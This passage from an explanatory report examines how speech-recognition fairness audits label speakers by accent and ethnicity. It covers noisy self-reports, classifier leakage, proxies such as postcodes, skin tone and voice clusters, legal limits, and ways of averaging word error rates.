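| Scotland | 3.54 |
| Ireland | 3.49 |
| United States | 3.43 |
| India | 3.33 |
| Australia | 3.04 |

These ratings are surprisingly low for real speakers. Mislabelling is one possible reason, and background noise is another. American listeners gave one synthetic voice 3.70, which is higher than the rating for real Americans, and Li Xinyuan and colleagues think that noise in the real recordings lowered their ratings. If so, judgements of accent depend partly on recording quality, and listeners checking accent labels are more likely to reject those of people with poor equipment.

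Listeners agree less when they have to say what exactly differs between two accents. In *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026), they marked the parts of words in which synthetic speech differed in accent from a reference. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.18 to 0.23. Kappa compares the observed agreement P_o with the agreement P_e that would occur by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

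If two listeners each marked a fifth of the word parts at random, they would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of them. A kappa of 0.2 would correspond to agreement on about 74%, which is hardly better. Deciding whether someone sounds Scottish is probably much easier than this task, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary accent labels. But such low agreement suggests that an auditor shouldn't rely on one listener to identify which sounds in an accent cause errors.

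One better procedure is the listening test in *Pairwise Evaluation of Accent Similarity in Speech Synthesis* (2025), in which listeners hear a reference recording and two candidates, and choose the candidate with the more similar accent. All the recordings have the same words, and the reference speaker is of a different gender from the candidates, so listeners cannot simply match voices. Listeners are also told to ignore sound quality. An auditor could use this method to check doubtful labels against speakers whose background is certain.

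The choice of listeners probably matters too. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), 25 people rated whether recordings in various English accents matched. Nineteen had American accents, three were English and one was Scottish. Such a panel might reliably tell a Boston accent from an Atlanta one but miss the difference between Leeds and Manchester.

### What a classifier's 95% accuracy means

An accent classifier is a program that assigns an accent label to a recording. In *CommonAccent*, Zuluaga-Gomez, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) trained one on Common Voice. It chose the speaker's own label out of 16 for 95% of the test clips, and for 97% when the training data also included noisy and speeded-up copies. This accuracy seems to suggest that the labels are consistent and that auditors could use a classifier to fill in missing ones.

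Neither conclusion follows, because the test set shares speakers with the training data. Some accents had few or no clips in Common Voice's official dev and test portions, so Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues pooled the train, dev and test portions and drew new test clips from the pool, at most 100 per accent. The official portions have no speakers in common, but the new split lost that separation, as Zhong, Richmond and colleagues found when they examined the code (*AccentBox*, 2024).

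The program could therefore recognise a voice or a microphone and give the label that went with it, whether or not the label is right. If a man with a strong Indian accent chose "us" as his accent, the program learns to associate his voice with "us" and is marked correct for answering "us" on his test clips.

Zhong and colleagues retrained an accent classifier on a later version of Common Voice with 13 accents. It correctly labelled 96% of new clips from speakers in the training data, but only 43% of clips from new speakers. Researchers He and Beigi found a similar drop with L2-ARCTIC.

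| Classifier | Categories | Same speakers | New speakers | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues' baseline | 13 accents | 96% | 43% | Not tested |
| He and Beigi | 6 first languages | 100% | 81% | 45% |

One accent classifier was 99.8% accurate within L2-ARCTIC, where its training and test sets shared speakers, but 45% accurate on recordings from elsewhere.

Classifiers have improved since then, though not enough to replace speakers' own labels. Zhong and colleagues raised their classifier's accuracy on new speakers to 56% by training it to rely less on individual voices; guessing would be right 8% of the time. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) describes this test set as having ten speakers per accent, so one unusual speaker can change an accent's result by ten percentage points.

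Feng and colleagues reported in 2025 that their accent classifier was 83% accurate for English, with categories that include South Asia and Oceania as well as the nations of the British Isles. In October 2026, Tseng and colleagues tested three classifiers on five broad regions, using recordings from several datasets. CommonAccent was right 56% of the time, Feng and colleagues' program 65%, and Tseng and colleagues' own program 76%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older two because only they could give answers outside the five regions, and those answers counted as errors.

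Tseng and colleagues also used two collections that none of the programs had been trained on, including the Speech Accent Archive. On the archive, the three programs labelled 79%, 84% and 90% of recordings correctly. These figures fell to 54%, 78% and 80% when every region had equal weight, because the programs did better on the regions with the most recordings, although auditors most need help with the regions that have few.

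The original 95% shows that a clip contains enough information to link a known speaker to a label. In the later tests, programs did far better than chance with new speakers, which shows that they also detect something about accents themselves. None of these figures measures how many Common Voice labels are right.

### Checking or replacing labels with a program

Li Xinyuan and colleagues filtered out doubtful self-reports by keeping a clip only if the location their program predicted matched the speaker's label. The last column of the table gives the program's precision, which is the share of clips assigned to an accent that also had that accent as their label.

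| Accent | Hours with this label | Hours kept | Share kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 432.5 | 222.7 | 51% | 73% |
| England | 133.8 | 35.2 | 26% | 52% |
| India | 130.7 | 113.1 | 87% | 89% |
| Canada | 90.4 | 64.8 | 72% | 13% |
| Australia | 67.5 | 34.8 | 52% | 80% |
| Ireland | 23.8 | 0.8 | 3% | 20% |
| Scotland | 23.0 | 1.5 | 7% | 9% |

The program rejected 97% of the hours labelled Irish, but it is implausible that almost everyone who chose "Irish English" was wrong. Irish listeners rated the real Irish clips higher than Indian listeners rated the Indian ones, yet the program kept most of the Indian clips. Li Xinyuan and colleagues say the program works less well for the British Isles, probably because of the radio stations in its training data. The filter was still useful for their purpose, since speech synthesis trained on the filtered clips sounded more Australian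 and more Filipino to local listeners. An auditor who used it would remove most Irish and Scottish speech and keep the clips that the program classed as typical.

A program can also predict accent labels for speakers who did not report an accent. Feng and colleagues tested this for Mandarin and German by calculating word error rates (WER) twice, once with the datasets' own labels and once with predicted ones. The pattern was the same with both sets of labels. Among Mandarin speakers, those labelled Standard Mandarin had the lowest WER and those labelled Southwestern Mandarin the highest.

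This is encouraging, but they used only clips where the program gave its answer a probability above 0.7. That leaves out people with slight or mixed accents, so the size of the gaps may be wrong even if their order is right. They also did not run this test for English.

It is also risky for the classifier and the speech recognition system to share a model. If an auditor used Whisper for both, a noisy recording could cause a transcription error and a wrong accent label, and the audit might report the effect of noise as an effect of accent. Feng and colleagues avoided this by predicting labels with Whisper and transcribing with a different model.

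In a Mozilla forum thread, *Thoughts on accents*, one contributor suggests letting a program sort recordings into clusters, without any human labels. Another replies that differences in microphones, speaking rates and vocal tract shapes would also affect the clusters, and that nobody could name the clusters without some labelled speech. Kim and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Their program grouped Indian speakers together without having trained on any Indian accents, but it had trained on labelled recordings of other accents, and the researchers needed labels to identify the Indian cluster.

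### Broad labels or free descriptions?

Broad accent labels put enough people in each group for a meaningful comparison, and they make audits easier to compare. Reid and Williams found that, of 12 open speech datasets, five did not record accent and none of the other seven used a standard code such as "en-AU" for Australian English. An auditor repeating a result on a second dataset therefore usually has to match one set of labels to the other, which is easier with a broad label such as "Australian" than with a narrow one such as "Sydney, mild".

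An accent label can be too broad to match to the labels in other datasets. Feng and colleagues combined many datasets and had to discard the clips labelled "British" because they could not tell which speakers were Scottish or Welsh. Researchers can merge a narrow label such as "Fife" into "Scottish" later, but they cannot split "British" without going back to the speakers.

Free descriptions are more accurate for people whom the menu options do not fit, and they let speakers decide how to describe their own accents. Reid and Williams value that choice for its own sake. They suggest that some people who wrote "European" or "Slavic" may not have wanted to name a country, given the region's history and current conflicts. More than three-quarters of English Common Voice speakers give no accent, and a classifier that labels them anyway overrides what may have been a deliberate decision.

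Detailed labels also carry risks for speakers. A description that only one person has used could help to identify them, especially when combined with their age and gender. Reid and Williams also warn that detailed accent data makes it easier to build classifiers that a police force or call centre could use to discriminate.

On balance, it seems better to collect speakers' own descriptions of their accents and then group them under broad labels for analysis. EdAcc does this. Its speakers described their accents and answered questions about their languages and where they had lived, and a linguist grouped the descriptions. The public dataset keeps the original wording so that others can group them differently. Common Voice has more than 20,000 labelled English speakers, so grouping by hand would take far longer, though Reid and Williams's code could do much of it. Mozilla could reduce the risk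 to individuals by publishing rare descriptions only as part of larger groups and sharing the exact wording with researchers on request.

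## Ethnicity labels and the proxies used when they are missing

An auditor cannot tell from accent labels, even perfect ones, whether a speech recogniser works less well for Black, Asian or Hispanic customers, because each of these groups includes people with many accents. The auditor needs to know the speakers' ethnicity, and the most direct way to find out is to ask them.

### What an ethnicity label records

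A self-reported ethnicity label records the option a speaker chose on a form. It contains no direct information about speech. A woman from rural North Carolina and the daughter of Nigerian doctors in Minneapolis may both tick "Black" and speak very differently.

Ethnicity options often follow a national census, and they differ between datasets. Fair-Speech has a single "Asian" group. Saha and colleagues note that EdAcc, the collection of video calls between friends, has separate descriptors for "Asian" and "South Asian". A speaker with Indian parents could reasonably choose either. Saha and colleagues compare groups only within each dataset, because differences between datasets may affect errors more than the speakers' demographics do.

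The form also determines how people with more than one ethnicity are counted. About one American in ten reported more than one race in the 2020 census. Fair-Speech's seven ethnic groups add up to 593, the total number of speakers, so each speaker has only one label, even someone with a Black mother and a white father.

How broad an ethnicity category is can change the result. In *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition Through Unsupervised Clustering*, Veliche and Fung (2023) tested a recogniser on voice commands from 867 people who could state their own ethnicity. This is the separate dataset that Meta described when it announced Fair-Speech.

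| Ethnicity | Recordings | WER |
|---|---|---|
| White | 15,208 | 6.2% |
| East Asian | 2,438 | 6.4% |
| Hispanic | 11,690 | 7.5% |
| Black | 12,293 | 8.7% |
| South Asian | 1,238 | 8.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1,536 | 8.7% |

East Asian speakers had nearly the same WER as white speakers, while South Asian and Southeast Asian speakers had the same WER as Black speakers. A single "Asian" group, weighted by number of recordings, would have a WER of 7.6%, close to that of the Hispanic group.

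The same recogniser's WER varied more by accent than by ethnicity. It ranged from 4.7% for native speakers from the American Midland to 11.2% for native speakers from outside the United States, a spread of 6.4 points, compared with 2.6 for ethnicity. Some of the accent groups were small, so part of the wider spread could be chance.

### Why auditors often lack the label

Most recordings of real customers don't include the speaker's ethnicity, and the law can make it hard to add. France has some of the strictest rules. In 2007 its Constitutional Council struck down a provision on "ethnic statistics". An amendment on the Assemblée nationale website quotes the decision, which says that studies of discrimination and integration may use objective data but may not rest on ethnic origin or race.

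The French data protection authority's *Recommandation relative au traitement des données à caractère personnel* (CNIL, 2025) applies the decision to surveys of employees.

| Question | Allowed in France? |
|---|---|
| Where were you born? | Yes |
| What was your nationality at birth? | Yes |
| How do you think other people perceive you? | Yes |
| Which of these ethnic groups do you belong to? | No |
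| What is your racial origin? | No |

CNIL's guidance covers only employers' surveys, though CNIL says some of the advice may apply elsewhere. An auditor of speech recognition who followed it would have to use birthplace or nationality as a proxy for ethnicity. A speaker born in Paris to parents from Dakar would be grouped with everyone else born in mainland France, unless the auditor also asked where the parents were born. Accent is not an ethnic category, so the auditor could presumably ask about it directly. CNIL lists accent among the reasons for discrimination that a survey may mention.

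In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Anonymous surveys fall outside the regulation, but speech recordings seldom count as anonymous because a voice can identify the speaker.

A further exception came into force in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that a company may process sensitive data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not do. The company must secure the data, limit their reuse and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The exception applies to high-risk AI systems but also extends to other systems, which matters because ordinary dictation software is probably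 not high-risk.

Europe's data protection authorities had recommended keeping the exception narrow, as the National Law Review reports. The duty to delete would make repeated audits harder, since a company would have to collect the labels again to check whether a gap had returned in a later version.

American companies can lack ethnicity labels too. Credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race but may not ask applicants their race, according to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018). Veliche and Fung, working at Meta, could not use speakers' postcodes or demographic details to train a recogniser. Auditors in this position either do without the labels or use a proxy.

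### Skin tone in Casual Conversations

Meta's first Casual Conversations dataset labels apparent skin tone instead of ethnicity. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), the paper describing the dataset, reports that 3,011 people each made about fifteen one-minute videos. Participants stated their own age and gender, and eight raters judged their skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). The paper says ethnicity was not labelled because a person's apparent ethnicity may differ from their actual one. This is a good reason not to have raters guess ethnicity, but it doesn't rule out asking participants to state it themselves.

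Three of the scale's six types cover white skin, two cover brown skin and only one covers black skin. The dataset's makers had mainly computer vision in mind, where skin tone can directly affect the image. For *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition: Casual Conversations Dataset Transcriptions*, Liu, Picheny and colleagues (2021) then had the videos transcribed and tested four recognisers on them. Meta had trained one on audiobooks and three on social media videos.

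| Skin type | Hours of speech | Audiobook model | Video model | Video model, more data | Largest video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 22 | 27.5% | 11.2% | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| II | 160 | 30.9% | 13.1% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| III | 135 | 34.6% | 14.0% | 10.4% | 9.0% |
| IV | 49 | 34.0% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| V | 89 | 37.5% | 15.0% | 10.1% | 8.9% |
| VI | 118 | 37.2% | 14.8% | 10.0% | 8.8% |

Meta AI's *A new resource to help measure fairness in AI speech recognition systems* (2022) summarises these results as worse performance for speakers with darker skin. This fits the audiobook model, whose WER, weighted by hours, was 32.2% for types I to III and 36.7% for types IV to VI. But for the largest video model, the figures were 8.5% and 8.8%, and type III, a light skin type, had the highest WER. Most of that model's apparent gap comes from the very low WER for type I, which makes up only 4% of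 the speech.

The order of skin types by WER also depends on which participants the auditor includes. On the whole dataset, the first video model had its highest WER on type V (15.0%). On the official test portion, which contains about half of the speech, it had its second-lowest WER on type V (11.0%) and its highest on type IV (12.6%). The tables do not separate the effect of skin type from that of gender. The largest model's WER was 9.9% for men and 7.5% for women, so a skin type with more men would have had a higher WER for that reason alone.

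Skin colour has no effect on sound, so it can only be a proxy for something that does. In the United States, dark skin makes it more likely that a speaker grew up among people who speak African American English. But skin type VI may also include recent immigrants from Lagos and people whose first language is Tamil. Meta AI suggests that skin tone may correlate with accent, but nobody can check this in the dataset because it records neither accent nor first language.

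Two years later Veliche and Fung used the same dataset and chose not to report WER by skin tone. Meta AI's *Introducing Casual Conversations v2* (2023) describes a second version of the dataset, in which participants stated their native language and the language or dialect they spoke. Annotators still labelled apparent skin tone, now also on the ten-step Monk scale. Auditors of speech recognition can now use the language labels and leave the skin-tone labels for audits of computer vision.

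### Amazon's postcodes and voice clusters

Amazon could not ask the users of its voice assistant about their ethnicity, so it tried two proxies, which *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes. The recordings date from around 2021, so the error rates are out of date, but the methods are still the clearest published example of a company using proxies for ethnicity to audit speech recognition among its own users.

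The researchers used each device's approximate location to find its US postcode, then used census data to see who lived there. If one census category made up at least 75% of a postcode's population, all speakers from that postcode went into a candidate "bottom" cohort for that category. Speakers from all other postcodes formed the "top" cohort.

They then compared the categories by the recogniser's confidence score, which is its estimate of the probability that a transcript is correct and requires no human transcripts. They kept the category with the largest gap. Its bottom cohort covered 431 of 41,696 postcodes and 48,000 of 4.5 million hours of speech, and average confidence there was 11.7% lower than overall.

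For a smaller set of recordings with human transcripts, 2 hours from the bottom cohort and 31 from the top, they calculated the relative WER gap:

relative gap = (WER_bottom − WER_top) / WER_top

The bottom cohort's WER was 41.7% higher than the top cohort's. Amazon did not publish the actual rates, but if the top cohort's WER had been 10%, the bottom cohort's would have been 14.2%. Request topics hardly differed between the cohorts, so different uses of the assistant do not seem to explain the gap.

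The second method grouped speakers by voice instead of location. A program turned each speaker's recordings of the assistant's wake word into a voice embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar voices. Another program sorted the embeddings into 50 clusters. The researchers ranked the clusters by the recogniser's confidence and made the lowest tenth the bottom cohort, which had a relative WER gap of 65.0%.

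| Method | Bottom cohort's share of the data | Relative WER gap |
|---|---|---|
| Postcodes | 0.8% | 41.7% |
| Voice clusters | 10.0% | 65.0% |

Dheram and colleagues concluded that voice clusters are the more effective way to find disparities. The clusters do identify a larger badly served group, which is useful to a developer. But neither gap estimates how much worse the recogniser performs for an ethnic group, because the researchers chose both cohorts for their poor performance. The two gaps also come from different recordings.

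Choosing the clusters with the highest error rates can produce a gap by chance alone. Suppose all 50 clusters have a true WER of 10%, but chance gives their measured averages a standard deviation of one percentage point. The worst five would average about 11.7% and the others 9.8%, a relative gap of 19% that would disappear on new recordings. Amazon had so much speech that chance probably had little effect on its choice. But the clusters could still differ in more than how people speak, such as in age or microphone quality, and Dheram and colleagues had not yet analysed who was in them.

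Amazon also did not name the census category, which could be an ethnic group, so readers cannot compare the result with an audit such as Koenecke and colleagues'.

### Human transcribers had trouble too

Three people independently transcribed each recording in the evaluation. They disagreed more often about speech from the bottom cohorts.

| Cohort | All three disagreed | Two agreed | All three agreed |
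|---|---|---|---|
| Postcodes, top | 16.9% | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Postcodes, bottom | 26.2% | 33.4% | 40.5% |
| Voice clusters, top | 11.8% | 24.6% | 63.6% |
| Voice clusters, bottom | 16.7% | 30.0% | 53.5% |

Dheram and colleagues summarise this with the probability that two randomly chosen transcribers disagree. When all three differ, every pair disagrees, and when two agree, two of the three pairs still disagree:

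disagreement = share(all three disagreed) + ⅔ × share(two agreed)

The paper reports rates of 27.6% for the top postcodes and 37.3% for the bottom ones, an increase of 35%. Those figures use a weight of ⅓, although the paper's formula has ⅔. The correct rates are 38.4% and 48.5%, an increase of 26%. The finding still holds but is somewhat weaker.

When all three transcribers disagreed, a fourth person settled the transcript. This happened for 26% of recordings from the bottom postcodes and 17% from the top ones, so the bottom cohort's transcripts are probably less accurate. Some of the 41.7% gap may therefore come from mistakes in the transcripts. Dheram and colleagues suspect that the transcribers had less exposure to speech like the bottom cohort's.

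### What Amazon did about the gap

The team then tried to reduce the gap between the postcode cohorts, using a newer type of recogniser for which the gap was 56.3%. Raising the bottom cohort's share of the training data from 0.8% to 9% reduced the gap to 46.2%. Giving the recogniser each speaker's cohort reduced it to 38.5%. Combining the two methods left a gap of 40.0%, no better than the second method alone.

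The researchers suspected that postcodes were too rough a guide to how people speak. To test this, they trained a program to tell the two cohorts apart by sound and applied it to training recordings from the bottom postcodes. It assigned only 40% of them to the bottom cohort. Speakers in the other 60% could still belong to the census category, because the program had learned from the same imprecise postcode labels and the team counted only predictions with a score above 0.75. Some members of the category may also not sound distinctive.

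### How a noisy proxy changes the gap

A proxy such as a postcode puts some members of the group in the wrong cohort. In the simplest case, an auditor can calculate how much this changes the gap. Let a be the average WER of the group's members and b that of everyone else. Let p be the share of the bottom cohort who belong to the group, and q the share of the top cohort who do. Then

WER_bottom = p × a + (1 − p) × b

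WER_top = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed gap = (p − q) × (a − b)

Suppose p = 0.75, q = 0.12 and the true gap is 10 points. The audit then finds a gap of (0.75 − 0.12) × 10 = 6.3 points. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove the same relation for any difference between two group averages. The formula for mislabelled accents is also the same, but in different notation.

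An auditor who knows p and q can recover the true gap by dividing the observed gap by p − q. The division also enlarges the standard error, so with p − q = 0.63, an audit needs 1 / 0.63² = 2.5 times as many speakers to measure the gap as precisely as it could with correct labels.

The formula applies to differences in percentage points. Converting a relative gap such as Amazon's takes a little more algebra and a value for q, which depends on the unnamed category. If p is 0.75, a relative gap of 41.7% between the cohorts corresponds to a gap of 72% between members and non-members if the category covers 12% of the top cohort, and 57% if it covers 1%. The value of p is also uncertain, because the census counts everyone in a postcode, while the audit includes only those who own the device.

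*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) uses the same relation in reverse. If mislabelling is the only problem, the cohorts whose data differ most also have the fewest mislabelled people. This reasoning would support Amazon's search for the largest gap as a way to find a clean proxy, but postcodes probably violate the assumption that mislabelling is the only problem.

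### When the proxy is itself related to errors

The formula assumes that group members in the bottom cohort have the same average WER as group members elsewhere, and that the same holds for non-members. Once group membership is known, postcode must not help predict errors.

Residents of segregated areas may speak differently from the rest of their group. In Amazon's data, the bottom cohort supplied only 0.8% of the speech. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.12, a cohort that small would contain about 5% of the group's members, and the other 95% could speak quite differently. The true gap is 10 points in every row of this invented example.

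| Members in the bottom cohort | Members elsewhere | Non-members | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5% | 15.5% | 5.5% | 6.3 points |
| 25% | 15% | 5.5% | 13.5 points |
| 10% | 16% | 5.7% | 2.0 points |

The second row could describe a group whose dialect is strongest where most neighbours share it. Dividing 13.5 by 0.63 would then make the estimate less accurate, raising it to 21 points. The third row could describe long-established neighbourhoods where people grew up speaking English, while recent immigrants live elsewhere.

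The neighbourhood itself can also cause recognition errors, if everyone there shares a local accent or lives beside a noisy road. Chen and colleagues give an extreme example from lending, in which a bank approves every applicant from a rich neighbourhood and none from a poor one. The rich neighbourhood is 70% group A and 30% group B, and the poor one is the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group finds rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

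When a speech audit uses neighbourhood as a proxy for ethnicity, the same observed gap can be consistent with very different gaps between ethnic groups. Suppose two neighbourhoods of equal size differ by 4 percentage points in word error rate. One is 70% group A and 30% group B, and the other is 30% group A and 70% group B. If errors depend only on the speaker's group, the gap between groups is 4 / 0.4 = 10 points. If they depend only on the neighbourhood, it is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 points. The recordings and census figures are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which gap is correct.

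Kallus and Mao (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that surnames and addresses, even combined with census data, are usually not enough to determine the disparity between groups. More recordings would not solve this problem, so an auditor needs at least some speakers whose postcode and ethnicity are both known.

Location proxies for race seem to overstate gaps more often than they understate them. Chen and colleagues found this with real mortgage applications, and the size of the error depended strongly on the threshold for assigning someone to a group. Amazon's 75% rule is such a threshold, and the result might have been quite different at 60% or 90%.

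Chen and colleagues propose using probabilities instead of a threshold. A speaker from an area that is 70% group A counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. In the lending example, this gives the true gap of 40 points because only the neighbourhood affects the outcome. Where members and non-members in the same neighbourhood have different results, the method is biased and tends to understate the gap. An auditor could report both the threshold and probability estimates, and a large difference between them would suggest that the result depends heavily on the proxy.

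### Google's dialect classifier

A program can also predict a speaker's ethnicity label from their voice. This avoids the problem of using neighbourhood as a proxy but creates another, because the sounds that reveal a dialect may also cause recognition errors.

Suppose an audit includes 100 Black speakers and 900 others. Of the Black speakers, 40 have many features of African American English and a WER of 25%, while 60 have few and a WER of 10%. The others have a WER of 8%. Black speakers therefore average 16%, which is 8 points higher than the rest. If a classifier labels only the 40 as speakers of African American English, their WER of 25% is compared with an average of 8.1% for everyone else, a gap of 16.9 points. A reader who takes this for the racial gap would think that gap is about twice its true size.

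*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification* (Garg, Huo and colleagues, 2023) describes such a classifier, which Google built for its voice search. The training examples of African American English were about 20 hours of CORAAL interviews and 23 hours of YouTube videos. The examples of other English came from YouTube and from Common Voice's United States recordings. Common Voice's menu had no option for African American English, so some of the volunteers in those recordings may speak it. CORAAL and Common Voice also sound different for technical reasons, so the classifier could partly have learned to tell the two sets of recordings apart by those differences. The YouTube videos reduce that risk because they supplied both kinds of speech.

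The classifier's accuracy depended heavily on the test. The table gives the precision of its labels and its recall, which is the share of all African American English recordings that it identifies.

| Voice search test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 79.4% | 30.6% |
| 200 checked recordings | 84.7% | 37.1% |
| 100 checked recordings | 89.0% | 94.7% |

Garg and colleagues emphasise the last row, but on the full set the classifier missed more than two-thirds of the African American English recordings. These misses would matter little if the missed recordings were typical. If 5% of all recordings were in African American English, the missed ones would make up only about 3.5% of the comparison group, and p − q would be 0.79 − 0.035 = 0.76. The missed recordings are probably not typical, though, because a classifier most easily misses speakers who use few features of the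 dialect, and the recogniser may also understand those speakers best.

The choice of regions then changed the result for the same recogniser.

| Test recordings from | WER, other English | WER, African American English | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern states, compared with regions where mainstream English is common | 5.2% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| The 70 largest metropolitan areas | 4.3% | 6.6% | 53.5% |

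The WER for African American English is almost the same in both rows. The gap doubles because the comparison speakers in the second row were easier to recognise. Reporting only the relative gap would wrongly suggest that African American English speakers fared much worse in the cities.

Garg and colleagues also compared short phrases that occurred in both African American English and other English. The WER was 2.1% for the African American English phrases and 1.2% for the others, so differences in wording cannot explain the whole gap.

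The classifier's main purpose was to find training data. Google trained the recogniser further on the African American English it identified, which reduced the first gap from 25.0% to 15.4% without raising the WER for other speakers. But Google also used the classifier to select the test recordings, so the improvement may be smaller for people whose African American English it does not detect. Garg and colleagues call for tests on recordings selected in another way.

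### Voice clusters and synthetic speakers

Clustering requires no labels, so it also works where no census data exist. Veliche and Fung compared such clusters with the speakers' own descriptions of themselves. The voices separated most clearly by gender. Non-native speakers and native speakers from outside the United States also formed distinct clusters, but accents within the country overlapped. Hispanic speakers tended to cluster with either white or Black speakers, and the clusters did not correspond to skin tone. An auditor who treated voice clusters as ethnic groups would therefore partly be comparing men with women.

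In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis trained simple programs to predict speakers' labels from the internal states of three recognisers. The programs identified speakers' sex very well and their accent much better than chance. The researchers then shifted the internal states of worse-served speakers towards those of a better-served group, but this never lowered WER by as much as 0.7 points. In one test with male speakers, the share that a program classed as female rose from 8% to almost 100%, while WER rose slightly. So even when a program can detect a group in a recogniser's internal states, this does not show that the detected difference causes the errors.

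*Vox-Profile* (2025) predicted accent labels for VCTK, an English dataset, and found similar patterns in WER with predicted and real labels. Neither this study nor Feng and colleagues' test on Mandarin and German predicted ethnicity, and both used only confident predictions. If the program is less confident about noisy recordings, the audit loses some of the speech with the most errors.

Audits can use synthetic speech instead of real speakers. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) generated 24 voices that combine gender, age band and accent group, all with the same 120 texts and ten expressive styles. Because the texts are the same, differences in wording cannot cause a gap between groups, and nobody has to disclose personal information. But the labels describe the voice requested, so if the speech generator exaggerates an accent or produces a bland version of it, the audit measures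 errors on that imitation. The quality of the imitation also matters under European law, which lets companies use sensitive data only if alternatives such as synthetic data would not be adequate. An auditor could test whether synthetic voices are adequate by comparing the gap they produce with the gap for a small number of consenting speakers.

### Should anyone infer ethnicity from a voice?

The privacy objection is that people who have not stated their ethnicity may not want a company to guess it. CNIL counts perceived racial or ethnic origin as sensitive data, so a program's guess about a caller would probably qualify even if it were wrong. A call centre could also use the program to discriminate, as it could with an accent classifier. Meta's terms for both Casual Conversations and Fair-Speech forbid users from developing models that predict the labels.

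The opposing argument is that companies do not repair gaps they have not measured. Using postcodes as a crude proxy, Amazon's team reduced the bottom cohort's WER by 10%, while the top cohort's rose by only 1.6%. The team could not have seen these changes without grouping speakers in some way.

Veliche and Fung's results are better evidence for recording speakers' ethnicity. They gave their recogniser cluster numbers but no demographic labels during training, and WER fell for every ethnic group. They describe this as an improvement in fairness, but WER fell by similar amounts for Black speakers (8.65% to 8.31%) and white speakers (6.15% to 5.79%), leaving the gap between them at 2.5 points. The gap between South Asian and white speakers grew from 2.5 to 2.8 points. These gaps could be measured only because the test speakers had stated their ethnicity.

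In this example, the training data had no ethnicity labels, and only 867 volunteers in the test data had them. An audit needs labels only for a few hundred people who agree to be labelled, so there is seldom a good reason to infer ethnicity from customers' voices. Volunteers may differ from other customers, but their labels do not depend on how they sound.

CNIL recommends that employers let an outside organisation hold employees' answers and report only combined results. A speech company could likewise send its transcripts to the organisation holding the labels and receive one WER per group, without learning any individual's ethnicity.

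Lamy and colleagues show that deliberately adding errors to the labels can protect speakers' privacy even from whoever holds the labels. With two groups, for example, each speaker could privately toss two coins and give the wrong label if both land heads. About a quarter of the labels would then be false, so no single label would prove which group a speaker belongs to. The coin tosses are unrelated to anyone's voice, so the simple formula holds exactly, which it does not for postcodes or dialect classifiers.

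With two groups of equal size, p is 0.75 and q is 0.25, so the observed gap is half the true one and the audit needs four times as many speakers for the same precision. For a group that makes up 12% of speakers, p falls to 0.29 and q to 0.04, so the observed gap is only a quarter of the true one. The method therefore needs a much larger sample for small minorities, unless the auditor recruits extra members of them. It would probably not be allowed in France, because speakers would still have to answer a question about their ethnic group.

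## How errors are averaged and tested

Once every speaker has a label, an auditor has to combine thousands of transcripts into one WER per group, then judge whether the difference between groups could be due to chance. Two auditors with identical transcripts can reach different conclusions at this stage.

### Pooling recordings or averaging speakers

An auditor can calculate a group's error rate by pooling its recordings and dividing all the errors by all the words, or by averaging the error rates of its speakers. In the earlier invented example of the Scottish clips, the two methods rank the groups in opposite order.

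| Speaker | Words | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, speaker 1 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Group A, speaker 2 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Group A, speaker 3 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| **Group A** | 1,000 | 80 | **8% pooled, 15% speaker-averaged** |
| Group B, speaker 1 | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Group B, speaker 2 | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Group B, speaker 3 | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| **Group B** | 1,000 | 100 | **10% pooled, 10% speaker-averaged** |

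Pooling makes group A look better served than group B because one easily understood speaker supplied four-fifths of group A's words. The other two speakers in group A have twice the word error rate of anyone in group B.

Herron and colleagues recommend speaker averaging for this reason. Pooling is still useful for measuring the share of all words the software gets wrong, which a company might use to estimate how much correcting its customers do. Speaker averaging is better for claims about the people in a group, but it gives someone with a single short recording as much weight as someone with a hundred, even though a WER from one recording is mostly noise.

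Some auditors instead average the WERs of individual recordings. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six commercial systems on interviews with 321 people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and 216 people who do not. Averaging over recordings gave WERs 4 to 9 percentage points higher than pooling, presumably because short recordings tend to have high WERs and count as much as long ones in this average. The gap between the two groups was 6 to 12 points with either method. The choice of method therefore affected the level of WER more than the conclusion, but it would distort a comparison with an audit that averaged differently.

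### Why chance depends on the number of speakers

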